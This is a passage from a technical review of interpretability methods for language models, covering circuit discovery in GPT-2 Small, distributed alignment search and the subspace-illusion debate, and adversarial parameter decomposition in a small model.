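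Another choice is whether to test the connections or only the components they join. If a search keeps just one connection from a head, an edge-level test preserves only that connection, while a source-level test preserves every connection from the head. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), source-level testing raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from keeping or removing whole heads, so it supports their choice of heads more than their account of the connections between them.

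The size of a circuit depends on how it is defined. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and examined individual MLP neurons and attention channels, the single coordinates that heads copy. For a typical prediction, 53 of these components contributed 90% of the net score that all of them together gave to the predicted token. Removing 13 changed the prediction, while keeping only 8 at that position was enough to reproduce it. Similarly, one unit of the redundant pair is enough to produce the output, but both must be removed before the output fails.

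Counting by absolute size instead would give thousands of components, because the contributions against the predicted token were about 20 times the net score. Oskin regards most of this opposing activity as housekeeping in the residual stream. That may be right, but a count based on the net score could also leave out components such as the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues thought their explanation needed.

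### Other prompts and other tasks

A circuit found by averaging over many sentences may not describe how the model processes any particular one. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including the one about Mary and John, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

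The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each individual circuit under integrated gradients and 78.4% under RelP when the components were heads and whole MLPs, but only about 4% under either method when they were single MLP neurons. However, the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, while for heads and MLPs the average difference was only 5.4 percentage points under RelP and close to zero under integrated gradients.

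The lack of specificity comes mostly from shared MLPs. In the two Gemma models, integrated gradients produced circuits that were 93.5% and 98.5% MLPs, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of attention heads. Li and Subramani's results therefore provide little evidence about whether the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small are specific to their task. For the sentences about Mary and John, removing the selected neurons had little more effect than removing random ones, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that attention heads do most of the computation.

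The choice of method affected the circuit's components more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the integrated-gradient and RelP circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). Two integrated-gradient circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone comparing circuits from two papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in the model.

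Changing the wording can matter even within a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two studies of the sentences about Mary and John. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits grouped by prompt template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the published circuit consistently fails on some ordinary inputs. An average score can hide these failures because good results on most sentences outweigh complete failure on a few.

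Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, measured how well circuits transfer to new prompts. They studied how models distinguish living from non-living things, using sentence beginnings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for something like a storm. GPT-2 Small's circuit reproduced at least 85% of the difference between such pairs. Its accuracy was 95% when only the sentences changed, but 5% when the kind of noun expected also changed, compared with 86% for the full model.

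### Connections that matter only together

Senthil Kumar's main experiment changes the model so that a smaller circuit can do the task. The method, circuit condensation, repeatedly cuts the connections with the lowest integrated-gradient scores. After each round of cuts, it trains a small set of added weights until the remaining circuit matches the original model's output. It undoes the cuts if accuracy on the task or on general text falls too far.

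Condensation left GPT-2 Small with 58 connections among 24 heads on the sentences about Mary and John. An ordinary circuit with the same accuracy, found without changing the weights, needed 256 connections and 61 heads. The condensed circuit included 17 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, and the ordinary one included 25.

Senthil Kumar then switched off the connections in these circuits one at a time and called a connection individually necessary if accuracy fell by at least 5 percentage points. Across eight models with three runs each, the median share of such connections was 0% in ordinary circuits and 15% in condensed ones. Senthil Kumar also removed all of a condensed circuit's connections at once, leaving the rest of the model intact. Median accuracy fell from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while removing an equal number of random connections left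 it at 98%.

Most of the connections look dispensable one at a time, although the whole set is clearly necessary. But the 0% result doesn't prove that every connection in an ordinary circuit has a substitute. Accuracy changes only when the wrong name overtakes the right one, so removing a connection could lower the logit difference from 3 to 2 on every sentence and the connection would still count as unnecessary. Each connection in a large circuit also tends to contribute a smaller share of the circuit's effect. Across all four tasks in the study, every connection was individually necessary in the median circuit with eight or fewer connections.

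Smaller circuits made it possible to test connections in pairs. Every circuit tested contained at least one interacting pair, and connections typically had about seven interacting partners. In 87% of the strong interactions, removing both connections did less damage than the two separate removals combined, as in the joint pair. This would be expected after a search has discarded redundant connections, since those that remain are more likely to depend on one another. Senthil Kumar suggests another explanation, that removing one connection may use up most of the margin between the right and wrong answers, leaving less for the next removal to reduce.

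Senthil Kumar also tested every subset of the connections in 19 of the smallest circuits. Eleven of these circuits were exactly minimal, meaning no smaller subset was accurate enough. The worst had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough. For the sentences about Mary and John, only two of the seven circuits tested were minimal.

Condensation changes the weights, so a condensed circuit doesn't necessarily show how the original model works. In one comparison of the two, Senthil Kumar replaced what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers with what they send on another sentence, and counted how often the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' algorithm predicts. It did so for 93.0% of sentence pairs in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2 Small. Replacing what random connections carry produced the predicted change about 1% of the time, so the S-inhibition heads clearly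 matter, but other routes probably carry some of the same information in the original model.

#### A search for backup circuits

Punzo and colleagues looked for such alternatives in their four models. They removed the most important connections from the network and repeated the search, then repeated it again after removing the whole circuit. Neither search found a strong backup. This contrasts with the backup name movers and suggests that redundancy varies between tasks.

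The result may also have a simpler explanation. Removing the 20 highest-scoring connections destroyed nearly all of the behaviour in every model, and the connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important. Wang and colleagues had found that the first MLP was the only one whose removal alone disrupted their task in GPT-2 Small. If many tasks depend on this MLP, cutting it off from the input would leave any backup circuit without the information it needs. The search would then find no backup circuit, even if the later layers contained spare components.

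### Many circuits or one mechanism

The redundant pair has two equally faithful circuits, one containing only a and the other only b. Méloux and colleagues (2025) also found, in networks small enough to check every candidate, that several different circuits passed the usual tests, as did several interpretations of what the parts did. If a search returns just one of many valid circuits, it is an overstatement to describe that circuit as the way the model does the task.

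Bayat Makou and colleagues reply that different circuits may each capture part of the same mechanism. They used ACDC on five Pythia models with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must output D when A B C appears again. They repeated the search with common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures, three times each, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues could also swap internal activations between prompts with rare and common tokens without disrupting the copying. They conclude that the differences came from the search, which has to choose among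 interchangeable connections.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to switch between two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could have reliably detected an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own kind of token, so the circuits may still have a smaller specialisation.

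This is good evidence for one mechanism in a simple copying task, but the evidence is more limited for the sentences about Mary and John. When Senthil Kumar repeated the condensation with different random seeds, a median of 93% of the smaller circuit's connections also appeared in the larger one. That suggests a stable core, but all the runs used the same method and the same kinds of sentence.

Two circuits can also give the same answers on every prompt and still work differently. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the duplicate token heads find the first "John" directly, while the induction heads find it through the word that follows. Both pass on the same position. If one circuit kept only the first route and another only the second, swapping the positions they found would therefore change nothing. To tell the circuits apart, a researcher would have to intervene before the position is found,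 for example by patching the previous token heads, which only the second route needs.

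## Intervening on directions instead of neurons

Each attention head in GPT-2 Small computes 64 numbers at every token, and these can encode both a name and its position in the text. Replacing the head's whole output replaces both. Changing single neurons doesn't necessarily separate them, because a network may spread one feature over many neurons and use one neuron for many features.

### Directions and superposition

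Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network of two hidden neurons. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. The neurons compute

H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

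Suppose p is 0 and q is 1, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if p were 1. The obvious way is to copy H1 from another run where p is 1. If q is 0 there, H1 is 0.94, the sum becomes 1.88, and the network correctly switches to "true". If q is 1 there, H1 is only 0.60, the sum is 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The experiment gives different results for the same value of p because H1 also depends on q.

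The network represents p and q separately, along directions that mix the two neurons. A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. An activation's value along a direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' values. Along the direction (0.94, 0.34), this value is 0.94H1 + 0.34H2, which equals p whatever q is. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

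Many interpretability researchers assume that networks encode most features as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the activation h. A network may also have more features than neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so changing an activation along one direction can disturb other features too. With three features in two neurons, for example, the directions could be 120 degrees apart, and raising the value along one by 1 would lower the value along each of the others by 0.5.

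A plain sum also loses order, so if each number has one vector, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks instead combine each item's vector with a vector for its position. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, activations built this way produced the right output 99.97% of the time on average. The direction to change for "7 in third place" may therefore differ from the one for "7 in second place".

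### Swapping part of an activation

To change only some directions, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces part of the base activation:

h′ = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

The rows of R are the chosen directions. They are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying the difference between the two activations by R gives the difference along each chosen direction, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns the result back into a change to the neurons. The part of the activation perpendicular to the chosen directions keeps its base value. If the rows of R span the whole space, this is ordinary activation patching.

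In the two-neuron network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34). The base activation for p = 0 and q = 1 is (−0.34, 0.94). A swap from any source with p = 1, whatever its q, changes this to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is then 1.88 and the answer is "true".

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows R in advance. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns R from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. The researcher writes the algorithm as a high-level causal model, a small set of variables with rules for computing each one from the others. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

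Their main example is a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if the two pairs match in kind, so that both are equal or both are unequal. The hypothesis is that the network first works out whether w = x and whether y = z, and then compares the two results. To test the variable for the left pair, DAS repeats these steps:

1. Choose a base input such as (A, A, B, C) and a source such as (D, E, F, F). The base has an equal left pair and an unequal right pair, so its answer is "false".
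2. Work out what the algorithm would answer if the left variable came from the source. The left pair would count as unequal, like the right pair, so the answer should become "true".
3. Make the corresponding swap in the network, using the current R.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A thousand inputs make a million base-source pairs, so researchers usually estimate the accuracy from a random sample of pairs, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes.

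The table shows the best interchange accuracy in the first layer of small trained networks that solved the task perfectly. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| How the researchers chose what to swap | Both equalities | Left equality only | Identity of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the DAS directions | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

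A researcher who swapped only whole neurons would have concluded that these networks don't compute the two equalities. The low scores in the last column show that DAS doesn't succeed with every algorithm that solves the task. Geiger and colleagues then searched for the identity of w within the directions for left equality and again scored about 0.50. The network seems to represent whether the objects are equal but not which objects they are. The scores are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train R, so they probably overstate how well the directions would work on new pairs.

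A second experiment shows that even perfect interchange accuracy can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the model has to judge whether the first sentence makes the second true. DAS found directions in layer 9 that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, with an interchange accuracy of 1.00. But these directions could be split into one set for each word, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT may therefore have stored only the two words at that layer and computed their relation in later layers.

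In DAS, the researcher chooses how many directions each variable gets. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number as well.

### The subspace illusion

Because DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired answer, it can find one that works through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

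Two neurons are enough to produce it. Suppose h1 carries a feature and is always −1 or 1, while h2 is always 0. The output depends only on h2, so it is always 0 and the network ignores the feature. Now take the direction (1, 1)/√2 and swap from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0):

1. The value along the direction is 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the base, a difference of √2.
2. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives a change of (1, 1).
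3. The new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1. The reverse swap gives (0, −1) and an output of −1, so the output now follows the feature perfectly. Yet swapping h1 alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping h2, alone or together with h1, has no effect because h2 is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected and h2 dormant. The diagonal direction carries information from h1 and affects the output through h2.

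#### Name positions in GPT-2 Small

MLPs have many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so its hidden activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without changing its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find two directions for whether the right name comes first or second, one in the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task, while the residual stream at that point must carry the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. A successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name.

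The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one on average. The last column shows how often the model predicted the wrong name after the swap.

| What was swapped | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
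| MLP: all hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results follow the same pattern as the two-neuron example. One direction has a large effect, but most of it depends on a part that can't influence the output, and swapping the whole MLP has no such effect. The residual-stream direction hardly needs its disconnected part. (The model has no exactly disconnected directions there, so Makelov and colleagues counted those that the three name movers' queries ignore.)

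Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP with one that had random weights, trained a direction in it, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more. A direction found in an untrained MLP can't be evidence of what the trained MLP computes. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream, because the signal also passes into those MLPs.

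#### Factual recall and editing

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. A direction trained on two prompts could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP activation.

This may explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where tracing doesn't find it, which Hase and colleagues left unexplained. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing the activation along one direction. Without that direction's disconnected part, the edits raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the maximum possible increase. ROME can therefore succeed by creating a new path through an MLP, whether or not that MLP stored the fact.

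#### Two interpretations of the same swap

The MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. In the two-neuron example, the activation (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Both diagonals carry the feature, and they contribute ½ and −½ to h2. Swapping only the first changes its contribution but leaves the other at −½, so h2 moves away from 0. On this interpretation, the experiment reveals a balance like the one between the compensating unit and the unit it copies.

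Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because the cancellation would have to be almost exact and occur in many MLPs. The result with random weights supports their view.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output, so a direction that represents a feature will often have a disconnected part. They see this as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information.

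To show that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, Wu and colleagues applied it to a three-neuron network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. For an input x, the neurons h1, h2 and h3 have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h2 + h3, so the network copies its input through h3. Wu and colleagues calculated that swapping h3 from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, but that swapping only the connected part of h3 raises it to 1.8. The test would therefore reject h3, even though h3 does the copying.

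This calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. The swap formula requires directions of length 1, and when the connected part is rescaled to that length, it also raises the output to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the discrepancy larger. The test still isn't much use in this network, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes it. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it, and swapping along that direction always replaces the whole output.

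Their objections to the experiments are more practical. If a direction changes 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets about 91% right, they count that as finding nothing. They also distrust the logit difference as a measure, because it can fall by half while the model's behaviour hardly changes. This happens, for example, when a swap lowers the probability the model gives the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%.

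That is true, but GPT-2 Small normally favors the right name far more strongly. Its average logit difference in these experiments was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. The effect is large even though it rarely changes the answer, and it still needs an explanation because swapping the whole MLP doesn't produce it.

The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work on any other fact. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, since its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

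#### What both sides accept

The two groups agree on most of the results for GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% by itself. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 weakened a direction that spanned all the heads more than leaving out any other head, but those two together scored less than 20%. So the position of the name is easy to change through all the heads together but impossible to change through any one of them, at least by a measure that counts only changed answers.

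Both groups also want directions tested on examples not used in training. Wu and colleagues add that there should be many training examples, that the algorithm should be more interesting than "return the source's answer", and that interchange accuracy should be high compared with the model's ordinary accuracy. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking which components write to the direction and which respond to it. Their other controls are swapping the whole component and removing the disconnected part, but Wu and colleagues don't accept the removal as a test of whether a direction is real.

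Part of the dispute is about what "represents" should mean. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every matching intervention, this doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. To claim a location, one must also assume which parts of the network correspond to which variables.

### How flexible the map may be

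DAS looks for features along straight lines because R only rotates the activation before the swap, but causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version in which a researcher can use any learnable, invertible function to turn the activation into separate variables, swap one of them and convert the result back.

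Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this function is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible answer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible function can then identify the input from its activation and calculate the algorithm's variables by itself. After a swap, it converts the variables back into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The function therefore carries out the algorithm itself, using the network only to encode the inputs and answers.

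The experiments show that this can happen in practice:

- On the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear functions reached over 80% interchange accuracy in networks with random weights. With rotations, the first layer of a trained network had been the easiest to match to the algorithm, but this pattern disappeared with more flexible functions.
- On the sentences about Mary and John, they reached 100% in randomly initialised language models.
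- They also matched the algorithm for those sentences to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of this with rotations. DAS couldn't raise interchange accuracy in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the small-network result as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but that conclusion is reasonable only for networks that aren't too wide.

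Sutter and colleagues note that their strict definition excludes the random networks, because it requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers when nobody intervenes, and an untrained model doesn't do this. But this requirement doesn't exclude a trained network that solves the task by a different algorithm. The team also found that as Pythia models trained, simpler functions became enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the function may therefore be informative about the network, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

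#### Arguments for and against staying linear

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of function as part of the claim that a network implements an algorithm. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. The lack of known cases is a practical reason to try linear maps first, but it is weaker evidence that language models never represent variables non-linearly, since most searches have used linear maps.

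Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that flexible, non-linear methods substantially improved results in the part of the competition on locating variables in language models, which only one team entered. Given the proof by Sutter and colleagues, a more flexible map could score higher because it found a variable the linear map missed, or because it did more of the computation itself.

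Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no effect on the rest of the model. The model already has another direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A direction halfway between the two overlaps with both, so swapping in the activation for "the woman" along it also changes the direction that controls the verb, and can push the verb from "is" towards "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the number of the verb, although it does not.

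*Parasite Features* also reports finding such directions in trained models. Its experiments, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In ordinary sentences, the model uses the direction that controls the verb, so that direction isn't dormant. Checking whether a learned direction relies on a dormant part, as Makelov and colleagues did, could therefore miss this kind of error.

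## Perturbing weights jointly in small language models

Swapping a direction changes many units at once but not the weights, so it doesn't show which weights write along that direction or read from it. Two recent lines of research instead change thousands of weights together. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts and removes many combinations of them. Sampling methods add random noise to the trained weights and measure how the loss changes.

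### Splitting a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition writes a layer's weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, meaning that its rows are all multiples of one vector, v. It computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, using the entries of v as weights, then multiplies the vector u by that sum and adds the result to the layer's output. W may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

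A matrix of four weights shows how this differs from changing weights one at a time. The matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), is the sum of one subcomponent whose entries are all 1.5 and a second with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). On the input (1, 1), the output is (3, 3), and the second subcomponent contributes nothing because its positive and negative entries cancel. Removing it changes all four weights by 0.5 but leaves the output the same, whereas deleting any single weight changes the output. On the input (1, −1), only the second subcomponent contributes.

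Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a decomposition that meets four requirements:

- The subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any one input.
- Every set of subcomponents that includes the needed ones produces the original output.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

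Without the third requirement, a decomposition could contain one made-up part for every training text, built only to reproduce the model's output on that text. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table and would not explain how the model works. The third requirement rules it out because switching on the parts for other texts would ruin the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents, despite having rank one, did two unrelated jobs, one when the weighted sum was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. To encourage splitting these subcomponents during training, they added a penalty on how often the model needs each one.

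### Random and adversarial masks

To find out which subcomponents the model needs, the researchers train a second network that gives each one an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. They then multiply the subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact. If its importance is 0, its mask can take any value from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). Training penalises both high importances and any difference between the outputs of the masked and original models. A subcomponent should therefore get a low importance only if the output stays the same under every combination of masks that it and the other subcomponents might receive.

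In the two pairs of units worked by hand earlier, this rule gives both joint units an importance of 1. For the redundant units, importances of 0 and 0 fail because the masks could then remove both units, but 1 and 0 pass. The rule therefore shows that the output needs one of the redundant units, but which of them gets the 1 is arbitrary.

Nobody can test every combination of masks. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) drew r uniformly at random and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Random masks are a problem in a larger model because many small effects average out. Suppose 100 subcomponents each have an importance of 0, and half of them add 1 to a logit while the other half subtract 1. Removing any one moves the logit by 1, and removing all of them doesn't move it at all. Random masks typically move it by about 3, but a mask that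 removes only the half that subtract moves it by 50.

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the most damaging masks. It adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the masked output differ as much as possible from the original, and trains the decomposition to withstand these masks. After training with random masks alone, Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random predictions, even though the masks affected only supposedly unneeded subcomponents.

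An unlimited search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little noise that mostly cancels. A search could remove only the positive or only the negative noise, as in the example with 100 subcomponents, and every mechanism would then look necessary. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues use the same values of r for all the texts in a batch, so that the search finds faults common to many texts. They admit they have no satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be.

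### Decomposing a four-layer model

They decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of The Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token.

The table shows the loss on new text for different versions of the model. The last column gives the fraction of the original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

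| Version | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises perplexity from about 15 to 19, a level the original model reached after only an eighth of its training.

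The subcomponents also don't fully meet the third requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Giving equal probability to each of the model's 50,277 tokens would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masks from the longest search made the model assign high probability to wrong tokens.

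Two further results give mixed evidence on whether these subcomponents are the model's real parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that the method doesn't keep producing narrower ones. But a decomposition with another random seed gave rather different subcomponents. The average similarity between each write direction and its closest match in the other run was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical. The same measure was as high as 0.81 for transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

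The count of 205 also leaves out the network that predicts the importances. Going by its published dimensions, that network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, so the rule for when each subcomponent matters is complex even if the subcomponents are simple.

### Attention spread over several heads

A researcher who ablates attention heads one at a time assumes that each head is a sensible unit. Bushnaq and colleagues found that every query and key subcomponent they examined in layer 1 of this model had weights in more than one of the six heads.

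The match between a query and a key splits into a sum over pairs of subcomponents. Leaving aside the adjustment for distance between tokens, each pair contributes

(what the query subcomponent reads) × (match between what the two write) × (what the key subcomponent reads)

Because this is a product, neither subcomponent contributes without the other. One query subcomponent in layer 1 responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems" almost wherever they occur. But it affects the output mainly after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is", because those words activate the matching key subcomponents. After "he" or "they", it responds strongly but has little effect on the output.

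Another pair of subcomponents makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. One head in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a sweep over heads would probably label it the previous-token head, but several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent of this pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of these heads, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This is good evidence that the behaviour is spread across the layer more than it is located in one head. The pair is active on over 96% of tokens, though, so it isn't specific to any kind of text.

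### Six subcomponents or 150

The difference between ordinary and adversarial ablation is clearest on a single prompt. After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction in two ways. They found 6 by switching off the rest and 150 by using random and adversarial masks, and tested both sets.

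| What happens to the other subcomponents | "her" with 6 kept | "her" with 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and raise pronoun scores. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they leave out whatever normally suppresses other answers, so restoring an adversarially chosen set of the other subcomponents destroys the prediction. A search that used only random masks returned 14 subcomponents, which failed this adversarial test just as badly.

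Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, which usually ablates everything outside the circuit at once. This tests only one of a vast number of combinations. The completeness test on GPT-2 Small checks some of the others by removing subsets of the circuit. Still, 150 may be too many. With only one prompt, the search for damaging masks can exploit noise specific to that prompt. The shared masks were meant to prevent this during training.

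### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing what it writes should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in one MLP's down-projection that were active almost exclusively on the first character of an emoticon, and chose one. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". An edit like this can alter all 2.4 million weights in the matrix, but it changes the matrix's output appreciably only when the subcomponent is active.

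The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to do the same thing. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the hand edit did, but the rest of the data more. An adapter trained on 947 examples was better on both counts. They acknowledge that they picked a task with unusually specialised subcomponents. The experiment shows that someone can predict what changing a subcomponent will do, which is useful evidence about its function, but it doesn't show that editing subcomponents by hand is the best way to edit a model.

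### Does it work in larger models?

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and got much worse results. A language model acting as judge was given four texts on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth on which a different subcomponent was active, and was asked to find the odd one out. For the VPD subcomponents in Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 20% of the time, the same rate as guessing, so it could find no common theme in the texts. The subcomponents also overlapped heavily. On average, 44% of the tokens that activated either subcomponent in a pair activated both.

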